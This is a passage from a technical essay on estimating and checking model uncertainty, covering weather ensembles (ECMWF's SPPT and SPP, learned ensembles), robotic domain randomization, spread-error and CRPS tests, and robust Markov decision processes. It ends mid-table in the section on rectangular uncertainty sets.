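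The researchers added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy further, for about a fifth as many steps as the first time. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Fifty seconds of data were enough because the policy would fly the same course in the same hall. Residuals collected there are of little use for predicting the model's error in wind or sunlight, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift's perception can fail if its surroundings look different from those it trained in.

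### Perturbed starting states

Weather centres have decades of residuals, but the atmosphere never repeats a state closely enough for them to look up the five most similar moments. Instead, they sample many plausible errors and run a forecast with each, starting with errors in their estimate of the present state.

Data assimilation estimates the present state by combining a short earlier forecast with new observations. ECMWF runs this procedure many times with slightly altered observations and model physics, and the differences between the results show where the estimate is uncertain. It then adds singular vectors, the patterns of small changes that grow fastest over the first days of the forecast.

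Combining these pieces can create a state that no real atmosphere would have. ECMWF used to shift all the alternative states so that they centred on its best single estimate. If a cyclone's position differed between an alternative state and the best estimate, the shifted state could contain a cyclone with two centres. Polichtchouk and colleagues show this for Cyclone Freddy in February 2023. The 2026 upgrade shifts only the large-scale patterns and leaves small structures unchanged.

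Varying only the starting state is not enough to represent model error. *Representing model uncertainty* (Lock, 2023) presents experiments in which ensembles with perturbed starting states and one unchanged model had too little spread, meaning that their members stayed closer to each other than their average was to what happened. All the members shared the same model errors, so those errors never appeared as disagreement.

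### Multiplying the physics by a random factor

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and meteorologists call its formulas for clouds, turbulence and other processes smaller than a box parametrizations. These calculate tendencies, the rates at which small processes change the temperature, humidity and wind in each box. In October 1998 ECMWF began to perturb the tendencies with a scheme now known as SPPT, for stochastically perturbed parametrization tendencies:

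$$X' = (1 + \mu r)\,X$$

$X$ is the combined tendency from the formulas and $r$ is a random number between −1 and 1. If the formulas give 1 °C of warming in a box over three hours and $r$ is 0.3, this ensemble member warms the box by 1.3 °C. The limits on $r$ prevent the scheme from turning warming into cooling. The factor $\mu$ is 1 through most of the atmosphere and shrinks to 0 near the ground, where full perturbations made the model unstable. The same $r$ applies to temperature, humidity and wind throughout a column of boxes, so that the processes stay in balance with each other.

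The values of $r$ form a smooth pattern over the globe that changes gradually. The program builds this pattern from waves and updates the size $\hat r$ of each wave at every time step $\Delta t$:

$$\hat r(t+\Delta t) = \phi\,\hat r(t) + \rho\,\eta(t), \qquad \phi = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

Here $\eta$ is a fresh random number and $\rho$ sets its strength for waves of that length. With a time step of 20 minutes and a memory $\tau$ of six hours, $\phi$ is 0.95, so each new pattern keeps most of the last one. SPPT added three such patterns together. In the version Lock describes, the strongest had a standard deviation of 0.42, a length scale of about 500 km and a time scale of about six hours. The second had a standard deviation of 0.14 and scales of 1,000 km and three days, and the third had a standard deviation of 0.048 and scales of 2,000 km and 30 days.

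Lock also tested what happens without this structure. Drawing a new, unrelated $r$ at every grid point and time step added hardly any spread, presumably because the perturbations cancelled each other, as in the first row of the table of heating errors. In another experiment, each member kept a single value of $r$ everywhere for the whole forecast, and forecast errors increased. A constant $r$ amounts to assuming that clouds, turbulence and the rest are, say, 30% too weak all over the world for two weeks, which is a poor description of a model whose developers have spent years removing global biases. The tests used only eight perturbed forecasts on 11 dates, but *Stochastic methods for representing atmospheric model uncertainties in ECMWF's IFS model* (Lock, 2017) reports the same two results from an earlier version with 20 perturbed forecasts on 23 dates.

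SPPT worked well with the correlated patterns. Leutbecher and colleagues compared ensembles with and without it in 46 forecasts from across a year. Together with a second scheme that made little difference, it increased the ensemble spread of high-altitude winds by more than 20% in the tropics and by less than 10% at higher latitudes. It also improved the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a whole forecast distribution, by about 10% in the tropics and up to 2% elsewhere. SPPT took less than 2% of the computing time.

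SPPT's weaknesses come from tying the error to the size of the tendency. Physicists understand well how a clear night sky cools, but SPPT gave this cooling the same percentage error as the heating in a thunderstorm until a 2019 revision exempted it. SPPT also assumed no error where strong heating by one process cancelled strong cooling by another, because the combined tendency was zero. The scheme could change the strength of the heating in a column but not the height at which it occurred.

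SPPT also created and destroyed water, because it changed the humidity in the air without making matching changes to rain or evaporation. In long runs of a climate model, this widened the gap between global rainfall and evaporation tenfold, to 0.16 mm a day. The missing moisture caused an energy loss of 4.2 watts per square metre in the simulated climate, compared with a warming effect of about 3 watts per square metre from human greenhouse gas emissions. ECMWF added a correction in November 2016 that balanced the global totals, but the budgets of individual columns still did not balance.

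### Perturbing 27 uncertain elements

The replacement, SPP (stochastically perturbed parametrizations), moves the randomness inside the formulas. ECMWF introduced it in November 2024. *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP* (Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues, 2024) lists the 27 elements it perturbs, including the speed at which rain and snow fall, the rate at which rising clouds mix with the surrounding air, and the surface's drag on the wind. The scientists who wrote each formula picked the elements they considered uncertain and influential.

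In its basic form, the scheme multiplies the normal value of an element by $e^{\Psi}$, where $\Psi$ is a normally distributed random number. If $\Psi$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the element is usually between 0.61 and 1.65 times its normal value. The program then runs the formula as usual, so an error in the fall speed of rain changes the humidity aloft and the rain at the ground together, and water is conserved. Each element has its own independent random pattern. One member can therefore have clouds that mix too quickly and rain that falls too slowly, which changes the shape of the heating as well as its strength.

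These patterns are also correlated. Each has one component with scales of 1,000 km and three days, and another with scales of 3,000 km and 30 days. The choice goes back to tests of an early version with 20 elements. Leutbecher and colleagues report in the 2016 review that scales of 2,000 km and three days produced more spread and better forecasts than 500 km and six hours, and also did better than globally uniform perturbations. That early version was still less skilful than SPPT for most variables. Its developers concluded that it left out some sources of error, and spent several more years adding elements and adjusting the ranges.

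Their 2024 article compares the finished scheme with SPPT:

| Quantity | Effect of replacing SPPT with SPP |
|---|---|
| Imbalance in a column's water and energy | Down to about the level of an unperturbed forecast; under SPPT it was at least ten times that level |
| Spread high in the atmosphere, outside the tropics | 1–2% smaller |
| Spread of wind 10 metres above the ground, two days ahead | About 25% larger |
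| Forecasts of tropical temperature at two heights | About 10% better |
| Forecasts of tropical wind at some heights | 1–2% worse |

Forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground also improved. The smaller spread high in the atmosphere often helped, because SPPT had made some of those forecasts too uncertain. But some biases grew, because SPPT had shifted the model's average weather in a way that happened to cancel a fault in the model in some regions. SPP stays closer to the unperturbed model's averages, so it exposes these faults. Leutbecher and colleagues consider this desirable because it helps them find and fix the faults, although forecast users get a larger bias.

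The larger wind spread was partly a mistake. The ensemble produced spurious extreme winds, and the next version of the model, in use since 12 May 2026, perturbs the surface drag over a narrower range. This cut the spread of 10-metre wind by 15%. Polichtchouk and colleagues found that CRPS for wind and rain then became up to 3% worse. However, a weather station measures wind at one point, while a model predicts an average over a box several kilometres wide. Once they allowed for that difference, the wind scores of the two versions were nearly equal, so some of the extra spread had apparently been compensating for it.

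ECMWF's perturbations measure model error less directly than Swift's residuals do. Experts guessed a range for each element, and developers adjusted the ranges until the ensemble had about the right spread. Many different sets of ranges could produce that spread, so good overall scores are evidence that the total uncertainty is about right, but not that any individual range, such as the one for the fall speed of rain, is correct.

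### Learned ensembles

A learned weather model has no named elements to perturb, so FGN, the Google DeepMind method behind WeatherNext 2, perturbs the network. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) explain in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* that FGN represents epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately.

Four networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, represent epistemic uncertainty. They may give different predictions where the data fit more than one answer. Each network makes 14 of the ensemble's 56 forecasts, and each forecast uses the same network for all 15 days.

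To represent aleatoric uncertainty, FGN draws 32 random numbers at every six-hour step of each forecast. These feed into layers throughout the network that rescale its internal signals. The same 32 numbers apply everywhere on the globe, so each draw changes all 87 million values in a forecast step together. Training scores each location separately with CRPS, which does not reward realistic patterns across locations. FGN learned such patterns anyway, and Alet and colleagues think this is because, with so few shared random inputs, producing realistic patterns was the easiest way to score well everywhere.

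FGN thus represents a network's errors as lasting for the whole forecast and the weather's randomness as new every six hours. This is consistent with Lock's finding that uncorrelated noise is nearly useless. Her noise changed about every 20 minutes and from one grid point to the next, whereas FGN's stays fixed for six hours, about as long as SPPT's fastest pattern, and covers the globe. FGN also starts every member from the same estimate of the atmosphere, so its perturbations must also account for errors in that estimate.

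In tests on 2023 weather, FGN's spread closely matched its error at all forecast lengths. Its forecasts had some visible faults, including faint honeycomb patterns in humidity that followed the network's internal grid. One of the original four networks produced unstable forecasts, and the developers replaced it after noticing the problem in a validation year. If they had missed it, a training failure would have looked like uncertainty about the weather in the ensemble.

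Because the four networks share their data and design, they can disagree only about what these leave undetermined. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *WeatherNext 3* that models trained only on estimated past states of the atmosphere inherit any bias in those estimates. Four such networks will all inherit the same bias, just as ten heating models without a sun term will all miss the sun's effect. One result also suggests that separate networks add only a little. Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, built a small ensemble of three networks, and using one instead of three made its CRPS only 0.8% worse.

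WeatherNext 3 has only two separately trained networks, fewer than its predecessor, WeatherNext 2, and compensates with dropout, which switches off a random selection of connections inside a network. During training, the forecasts being compared at a given step share one selection, so their differences cannot come from dropout. In use, every ensemble member gets a new selection at every step, which increases the spread. Rasp and colleagues needed the extra spread because a network learns how much to produce from its errors on the training data, and its errors on new weather are larger. Anyone who measures a model's error on the data used to fit it will likewise underestimate the error. Even with dropout, WeatherNext 3 has too little spread for the strength and size of tropical cyclones, less than WeatherNext 2 had, and the larger network may have overfitted the cyclone records.

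Dropout is also the only source of randomness within each of Cheon's networks. Cheon found that it introduced 3.8 times as much variation near the equator as at high latitudes, but over three days the spread grew most around 50° north, where it increased 4.2-fold, compared with 1.5-fold at the equator. The regions of growth closely matched the storm tracks, where the real atmosphere amplifies small disturbances, although the training did not specify this pattern. So if a model's dynamics are realistic, a perturbation does not have to start where the uncertainty will end up.

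By late 2026, physics-based and learned ensembles are both in daily use. ECMWF runs its physics-based ensemble with the revised SPP alongside a learned one, AIFS ENS, and upgraded both in May. AIFS ENS takes its perturbed starting states from the physics-based ensemble and adds learned noise. On 4 December, Snell's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental learned forecasts for up to six weeks ahead. These use 24-hour steps instead of six-hour ones to limit the build-up of errors. WeatherNext 3 has been running since September, and Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) lists Search, Gemini and Maps among the products that use it.

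### Domain randomization

Roboticists usually represent model error by domain randomization, in which they train a policy in many versions of a simulator, each with different masses, frictions or delays. The method resembles SPP, but roboticists use it to change what the policy learns, and that depends heavily on how often the simulator redraws an error.

The choice between a gamble that pays 10 or 0 and a safe 6 makes this concrete. Suppose the gamble's chance of success $p$ is either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the policy chooses 20 times in each episode. The simulator can redraw $p$ before every choice or once per episode. In both cases, the first gamble succeeds 70% of the time. The average total rewards are:

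| Policy | $p$ redrawn at every choice | $p$ redrawn once per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe 6 | 120 | 120 |
| Always gamble | 140 | 140 |
| Gamble five times, then go on gambling only after at least four successes | 133 | 144 |

Reacting to past results increases a policy's reward when $p$ lasts for the episode but reduces it when $p$ changes at every choice, because past results then carry no information. A training program that redraws the error at every step therefore teaches a policy to ignore evidence about which world it is in. If the real $p$ is 0.5 and stays there, a policy that always gambles will average a reward of 100, while one that reacts to its results will average 112.

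A third option is to train the policy with one fixed value, such as the best estimate of 0.7. The policy then learns to gamble every time, and its training never includes a world in which gambling is the wrong choice.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They drew most of the physical properties, such as the puck's friction and the weight of the arm's parts, at random once per episode. A policy with memory could infer these properties from how the puck had moved. On the real robot, it succeeded about nine times in ten, compared with about two times in three for a policy without memory trained on the same variations. A policy trained without any variation never succeeded.

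The right schedule depends on where the error comes from. The weight of a robot's arm is constant, so a value that lasts for the whole episode describes it well, even though the same treatment of cloud physics made ECMWF's forecasts worse. Camera noise changes with every image, while a badly mounted camera gives every image the same offset. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI trained a robot hand with both kinds of error, adding one offset to the sensor readings for the whole episode and fresh noise at each step. Many errors lie in between, such as the wind errors a balloon controller meets, which last for hours and extend over many kilometres. For those, a pattern like SPPT's, with its memory $\tau$ estimated from the residuals, is more realistic than either extreme.

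Roboticists often choose the range for each simulator parameter by hand, and they can make it too wide. If a heating simulator varies the insulation from that of a tent to that of a modern house, the policy spends much of its training on buildings unlike the owner's, and it may learn to heat cautiously in all of them. Redrawing the insulation every half hour would cause a different problem, because the policy would never learn that a house that lost heat quickly last night will lose heat quickly tonight.

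## Checking that the stated uncertainty matches the error

The spread of an ensemble predicts how far its average will be from the truth. One outcome cannot test that prediction. If 70% of the members forecast a warm day and the day turns out cold, a 70% chance of warmth may still have been right. With a few hundred past forecasts and their outcomes, an engineer can test the spread using little more than averages and square roots.

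### The spread-error rule

Call the members' values $x_1, \dots, x_M$, their average $\bar x$ and the real outcome $y$. An ensemble is reliable if the outcome behaves like one more member, so that nobody could pick it out of a list of all $M+1$ values. For any one forecast, the members and the outcome are then independent draws from the same distribution, with some mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $M$ draws misses $\mu$ with a variance of $\sigma^2/M$, and the outcome misses $\mu$ with a variance of $\sigma^2$. The two misses are independent, so their variances add:

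$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar x - y)^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{M} + \sigma^2 = \left(1 + \frac{1}{M}\right)\sigma^2.$$

Nobody knows $\sigma^2$, but the ensemble variance $s^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2$ equals it on average. Over many forecasts, the mean squared error of the ensemble mean should therefore be $1 + 1/M$ times the average ensemble variance.

Reinforcement learning researchers often use ensembles of five models, for which the factor is 1.2 and the typical error should be √1.2 = 1.10 times the spread. With 50 members, it should be 1.01 times the spread. Leutbecher's *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems* ignores the correction for 50 members but advises making it for 20 or fewer.

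Some software divides by $M$ instead of $M-1$ when it computes a variance. *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) gives the factor for that version as $(M+1)/(M-1)$, which is 1.5 for five members. An engineer who omits this factor will find errors 22% larger than the spread and may conclude that a perfectly reliable ensemble is overconfident.

Measurement noise also makes the error look larger. If a thermometer is off by a random 0.5 °C, a true error of 1.00 °C appears as 1.12 °C. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, therefore subtract the variance of the measurement noise from the squared error before comparing it with the spread.

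The record must also be long enough to estimate the typical error well. A 100-day heating season with only about 17 independent errors gives the typical error to within roughly 17%. That is enough to notice errors twice as large as the spread, but not to tell an error-to-spread ratio of 1.10 from one of 1.22.

### A mistake that all members share

Now suppose that every member is too high by 2, while the spread is still 1. The shared bias adds its square, 4, to the mean squared error:

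| Members | Spread | Typical error if reliable | Typical error with a shared bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.10 | 2.28 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.01 | 2.24 |
| Infinitely many | 1 | 1.00 | 2.24 |

Adding ensemble members barely changes the last column and leaves the spread at 1. The central limit on using disagreement to detect misspecification is that a policy has only the spread, not the outcome, when it must act, and the spread is the same whether the shared bias is 0, 2 or 20.

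Comparing predictions with past outcomes reveals the bias, because the error is more than twice the spread, but only under conditions the record covers. The heating models without a sun term would pass this test on winter data, but relying on them would still overheat the house in spring.

Leutbecher recommends removing the bias before comparing spread with error. In this example, that would bring the typical error down to 1, so the ensemble would not need more spread. Widening the ensemble to a spread of 2.24 would also satisfy the rule for a large ensemble, but every forecast would still be centred 2 too high.

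### Rank histograms

A rank histogram shows how an ensemble fails in more detail than the single number from the spread-error rule. For each forecast, we count how many members predicted a value below the outcome. If five models predict room temperatures of 19.2, 19.8, 20.1, 20.6 and 21.3 °C and the room reaches 20.9 °C, the count is four. In a reliable ensemble, every count from zero to five is equally likely, so the histogram of these counts over many forecasts is flat.

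For normally distributed errors, the expected percentages are:

| Five-member ensemble | 0 below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Half the correct spread | 29 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 29 |
| Twice the correct spread | 8 | 18 | 24 | 24 | 18 | 8 |
| Correct spread, every member too high by 2 | 76 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In a rank histogram, too little spread makes a U shape, too much makes a dome, and a bias makes a slope. The range of five models' predictions doesn't cover all possible outcomes. Even when the ensemble is perfectly reliable, the outcome falls outside that range a third of the time. With 50 members, it does so about 4% of the time.

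### The continuous ranked probability score

An ensemble can be reliable and still useless. A forecast that gives the long-term distribution of January temperatures every January day is reliable on average, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to heat. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards both reliability and precision. Ephrati and Woodfield (2025), in *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score*, write it as

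$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i |x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_i\sum_j |x_i - x_j|.$$

The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome, and the second is half the average distance between members. Lower scores are better. Three ensembles centred on 20 °C show how the terms balance:

| Members (°C) | Score if the outcome is 20 | Score if the outcome is 22 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
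| 19.8, 19.9, 20, 20.1, 20.2 | 0.04 | 1.92 | 0.98 |
| 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.20 |

If the outcome is 22 °C, the second ensemble's members are 2 °C away from it on average. Subtracting half the average distance between members, which is 0.8, gives a score of 1.2. The narrow ensemble scores better on average if the outcome is always 20, and the second scores better if 20 and 22 are equally common. In general, forecasting the true distribution gives the best expected score, so a forecaster can't improve that score by overstating or understating the uncertainty.

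The formula penalizes small ensembles because it counts each member's zero distance from itself. Alet and colleagues trained FGN with a "fair" version that replaces $2M^2$ with $2M(M-1)$. The correction matters when comparing an ensemble of five models with one of 50, and it mattered even more in their training, which scored only two forecasts at a time.

CRPS also scores each place and time separately. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) point out in *FourCastNet 3* that shuffling the members of a perfect ensemble independently at every location would leave the score perfect, although none of the resulting weather maps would be physically possible.

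Shuffling in time is just as damaging to a controller. If each member of a heating ensemble has its own constant error, that error builds up over the day. Shuffling the errors among the members at every half hour makes them largely cancel, which cuts the spread of the daily total to about a seventh. The CRPS for each step is unchanged. An engineer should therefore also score the quantities that the policy's reward depends on, such as a day's total energy use or the coldest hour of the night.

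### Recalibration on past cases

Recalibration uses past errors to correct new forecasts. A common method first subtracts the average error, then measures every value as a departure from the seasonal average and adjusts each member:

$$x_i^* = \alpha\,\bar x + \beta\,(x_i - \bar x).$$

The number $\alpha$ scales the ensemble mean, and $\beta$ scales the members' distances from that mean. The engineer chooses both so that, over the past cases, the corrected members vary from day to day as much as the real values do and satisfy the spread-error rule.

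It takes two numbers because changing the spread alone can be the wrong repair. Dirkson and Buehner examine a simulated ensemble whose members stray twice as far from the seasonal average as the real values do. If the real values have a standard deviation of 1, the members have one of 2. The correlation is 0.9 both between two members and between a member and the truth. For a large ensemble the results are:

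| Treatment | Spread | Typical error of the ensemble mean | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Add random noise to every member | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Halve every departure from the seasonal average | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The correct repair for the original ensemble is to reduce its spread. The ensemble appears to need more spread because its spread is smaller than its error and its rank histogram is U-shaped. Adding noise makes the spread match the error and flattens the histogram, but leaves the forecasts three times less accurate than they could be. Both repaired ensembles pass the spread-error and rank tests, and only the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) distinguishes them.

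The algebra shows why this can happen. For a large sample, the gap between the variance that the rule calls for and the squared error is

$$\left(1+\tfrac1M\right)s^2 - (\bar x - y)^2 \;\to\; -(\Delta\mu)^2 + \Delta\sigma^2 - 2\,\Delta C.$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the bias, $\Delta\sigma^2$ is how much more a member varies over the whole record than the truth does, and $\Delta C$ is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. All three are zero for a reliable ensemble, but the total is also zero whenever they cancel. Dirkson and Buehner therefore propose checking each one separately.

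They found such a cancellation in the Canadian weather service's 20-member ensemble. After they removed the bias, its five-day forecasts of summer temperature just under a kilometre up over the southeastern United States had an almost flat rank histogram and nearly the right spread. But the members varied too much over the season, and the ensemble still gave unusually hot days too high a probability. The evidence covers one two-month period, so it shows that the problem occurs in practice but not how common it is.

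Recalibrating finished forecasts is also of limited use for training a policy. The policy trains on rollouts, and correcting a rollout after it ends does not change the states the policy encountered during it. The model's builder has to correct the randomness inside the model, as ECMWF did when it narrowed the range of surface drag in SPP.

### Good averages with opposite failures inside

FourCastNet 3 is a learned weather model that receives new random patterns at every six-hour step. Bonev and colleagues tested 50-member ensembles on dates throughout 2020 and found that the ratio of ensemble spread to forecast error was close to 1. The rank histograms showed slightly too much spread for the first 24 hours, then too little, before becoming flat.

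In *DIAL*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined the same model in much finer detail, dividing its forecasts into 3,584 cells by weather variable, spatial scale, forecast length and large-scale weather state. The error was at least 8% larger than the spread implied in 1,464 cells and at least 7% smaller in 1,267. Fewer than a quarter of the cells fell between these limits. The ensemble was generally overconfident about large weather patterns and underconfident about the smallest ones.

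Some mismatches between error and spread changed direction as the forecast went on. For west-east wind about five and a half kilometres up, at one intermediate spatial scale, the error was 12% larger than the spread implied after two days and 9% smaller after five and a half. A controller that used only the average mismatch over all forecast lengths would take too much risk on the second day and too little on the sixth.

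A fixed correction cannot repair an ensemble whose spread is too narrow in some conditions and too wide in others. Wang and colleagues tried one fixed correction for each variable and scale. It improved CRPS by 2.7% in cells where the error in spread kept its direction, but by only 0.1–0.2% where the direction changed with the weather or the forecast length. Their method, DIAL, uses recent weather to predict where the ensemble will need more or less spread, and adjusts the strength and persistence of the model's noise every six hours. It improved CRPS by 8.3% overall, but its lead over the best competing method was only 1.6%. The 95% interval for that lead is wide, from 0.05% to 3.1%, because the test year supplied just 60 starting dates.

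Reliability also varies by region. Leutbecher reported in 2009 that ECMWF's ensemble still had too little spread in the tropics, although it did much better elsewhere. Someone steering a balloon over the equator could not learn this from a global average.

The cases can also be grouped by the spread itself. A policy that becomes cautious when the spread is large relies on the error being larger at those times. Leutbecher sorted forecasts into 20 equal groups by predicted spread and measured the error in each. In the winter of 2008–09, ECMWF's one- and two-day forecasts had too much spread in the high-spread groups and too little in the low-spread groups. A policy relying on them would have been most overconfident when the spread was smallest.

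To test whether a varying spread is useful, we can compare the ensemble with a benchmark that puts the same error bars around the ensemble mean every day, based on past errors at that forecast length. ECMWF's ensemble beat this benchmark in forecasts up to about ten days ahead and matched it in longer ones. Among the four ensembles that Leutbecher compared, the most reliable was not the most useful. The Canadian ensemble had the most reliable spread in short forecasts but the largest error in its mean, and ECMWF's had the best continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

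### Rollouts that return to familiar states

The same checks apply to a learned world model. An engineer runs an ensemble of models from recorded states with the recorded actions, then compares the spread of their predictions with their error after 1, 10 and 50 steps. Researchers more often skip this comparison and assume that the models will disagree wherever they are wrong.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption for the recurrent latent models behind Dreamer, a widely used family of reinforcement learning methods. Such a model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The policy then trains on these predictions without any new images.

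The researchers used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move. They trained two versions of the model five times on each task, for a million steps each time. Alongside each model, they trained five small networks to predict the next latent state and used their disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty.

To measure the real error, they also trained a decoder that converts latent states into body positions. They then ran 50-step rollouts, replayed the same actions in the simulator and compared the positions. Some rollouts began in the states where the five networks agreed most, and others where the networks agreed least.

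| Start of rollout | Real error over 50 steps | Disagreement over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar state | Grows | Stays low |
| Unfamiliar state | Grows | Starts high, then quickly falls to the familiar level |

The disagreement correctly identified unfamiliar starting states, but within a few steps it stopped indicating the error, which kept growing. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones. The problem therefore arises when the model runs on its own outputs, which is how Dreamer trains its policy.

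Berger and colleagues attribute this to rollouts being drawn towards familiar latent states. When they projected the rollouts onto two dimensions, those from unfamiliar starts bent towards the regions that training had covered well. The five networks agree there because they were trained on plenty of data. Their agreement shows that they can predict what follows from the predicted state, but the real robot may be in a different state. Berger and colleagues call this part of their evidence qualitative, and it comes from inspecting plots of selected rollouts.

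From 1,000 random starts per training run, the model systematically predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. When it received fresh images at each step, its reward predictions were accurate. The overestimates probably arise because much of the training data comes from a policy that already performs well, so familiar states tend to have high rewards. A rollout that begins with the cheetah off balance could drift back to smooth running, and the policy would receive credit for a recovery that never happened. Penalizing disagreement would not prevent this, because the disagreement has already fallen.

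One weakness of the comparison is that it compares the accumulated error with the disagreement at each step. A running total of the disagreement would at least rise as the rollout gets longer, but Berger and colleagues do not report how well that total tracks the error.

Disagreement seems to work better in models that predict directly measured quantities, such as joint angles and speeds. Berger and colleagues ran an ensemble of such models on a similar simulated cheetah. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and error and disagreement were both high, so a program could have detected the failure and stopped the rollout. They also cite several earlier studies in which disagreement was informative about error in such models. Their own comparison supports trusting disagreement more in these models, but it is a single example from one environment, with a different model and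 a different version of the task. The models in an ensemble can also still share a bias, as the heating models without a sun term do.

### A checklist

The tests need data that was not used to fit the model or the correction. FourCastNet 3 was trained on weather up to 2016. Wang and colleagues fitted their correction to data from 2017–2020, made their remaining choices on 2021 and tested on 2022. Whole blocks of time are better than randomly chosen days, because neighbouring days share errors and a random split puts nearly identical cases in both the fitting and test data.

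The data should also include actions chosen by the new policy. A record made under the old thermostat contains few of them, and a learned model's error can be much larger for unfamiliar actions. A short supervised trial of the new policy can supply this data.

| Test | Held-out data | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | A full year, split by season, hour, forecast length and action | An average clearly different from zero in any group |
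| Error against spread, with the correction for ensemble size | The same groups, after removing the bias | With five members, a typical error far from 1.10 times the spread |
| Error in groups sorted by predicted spread | At least several hundred forecasts | Error that does not rise along with the spread |
| Rank histogram | The same forecasts, in separate groups | A slope, a U or a dome |
| Variance over the record, and correlations among members and with the truth | A whole season or longer | Members that vary more or less than reality, even if the spread looks right |
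| CRPS against constant error bars | A later year than any used for fitting | A score no better than the benchmark's |
| Totals and extremes over whole rollouts | Unbroken sequences as long as the policy's planning horizon | Single steps that pass while daily totals fall outside the ensemble |
| Replay of the trained policy's actions | New runs in the real system, including unusual starting states | Error that grows while disagreement falls, or predicted rewards above the real ones |

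## Training for the worst plausible model

Once an estimate of a model's error has passed such tests, a builder can use it to train a policy. In robust reinforcement learning, the builder takes all the models that are plausible given the evidence and looks for the policy that performs best under the worst of them.

### The robust Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions, rewards and a transition model $P$, which here gives the probability of each next state. The robust version replaces $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, the collection of transition models that count as possible, and looks for

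$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; R(\pi,P),$$

where $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if $P$ is the true model. We can picture the minimum as an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the model in which it does worst.

Suppose a policy faces a single choice between the gamble, which pays 10 with probability $p$, estimated at 0.7, and the safe action, which pays 6. If the estimate may be off by up to $e$, the adversary sets $p$ to $0.7-e$, and the gamble's expected payoff is $7-10e$. The safe action is better once $e$ exceeds 0.1. With the error of up to 0.2 assumed earlier, the gamble's expected payoff can be as low as 5, so a robust policy takes the safe action.

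A heating policy that acts 48 times a day faces far too many sequences to compare one by one. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed how to work through them one step at a time (the journal versions of both papers appeared in 2005). For a task with no fixed end, their robust Bellman equation is

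$$V(s) = \max_{a}\;\min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big].$$

$V(s)$ is the best return that any policy can guarantee from state $s$ onward. $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of distributions over the next state $s'$ considered possible after action $a$, and $p$ is one of them. The reward is $r$ and the discount is $\gamma$. For each action, the adversary picks the distribution that minimizes the reward plus the discounted future value. The policy takes the action that maximizes this minimum. A program can start from any guess for $V$ and repeatedly replace it with the right-hand side, computed for every state. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$.

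For the sets that Nilim and El Ghaoui recommend, finding the inner minimum requires only a search over a single number, and the total computing time grows only by a logarithmic factor. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that policy iteration, another standard algorithm, also finishes quickly when the set limits the error of each probability separately and the discount is fixed.

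### Rectangularity

The equation lets the adversary choose separately for every state and action. Researchers call a set of models with this property rectangular, because any horizontal position in a rectangle can be paired with any vertical position. Iyengar calls rectangularity a form of independence assumption and warns that it is not always appropriate.

Suppose a faulty valve sends a heat pump's warm water upstairs with an unknown probability $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, and downstairs otherwise. On each floor, the policy can rely on the heat pump, for a reward of 10 if the water arrives, or switch on an electric heater for a certain reward of 4. A rectangular adversary sets $p$ to 0.3 for the upstairs decision and 0.7 for the downstairs one. Relying on the heat pump is then worth 3 on each floor, so the robust policy uses both heaters and gets 8. But a real valve has only one value of $p$,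 so relying on the heat pump on both floors averages $10p + 10(1-p) = 10$ whatever $p$ is. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with the same structure, in which the adversary does best when a shared probability is 1 in one state and 0 in another.

The assumption also affects what a policy can gain from experience. Grand-Clément uses a small example that we can picture as a panel with two buttons. One heats the living room and the other the cellar, and nobody knows which is which. The policy presses a button at every second step and gets a reward of 1 at the next step if it chose the living room. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that knew the right button would earn 49.7. The return that a policy can guarantee depends on the adversary's freedom:

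| What the adversary may do | Best guaranteed return |
|---|---|
| Choose each button's effect separately | 0 |
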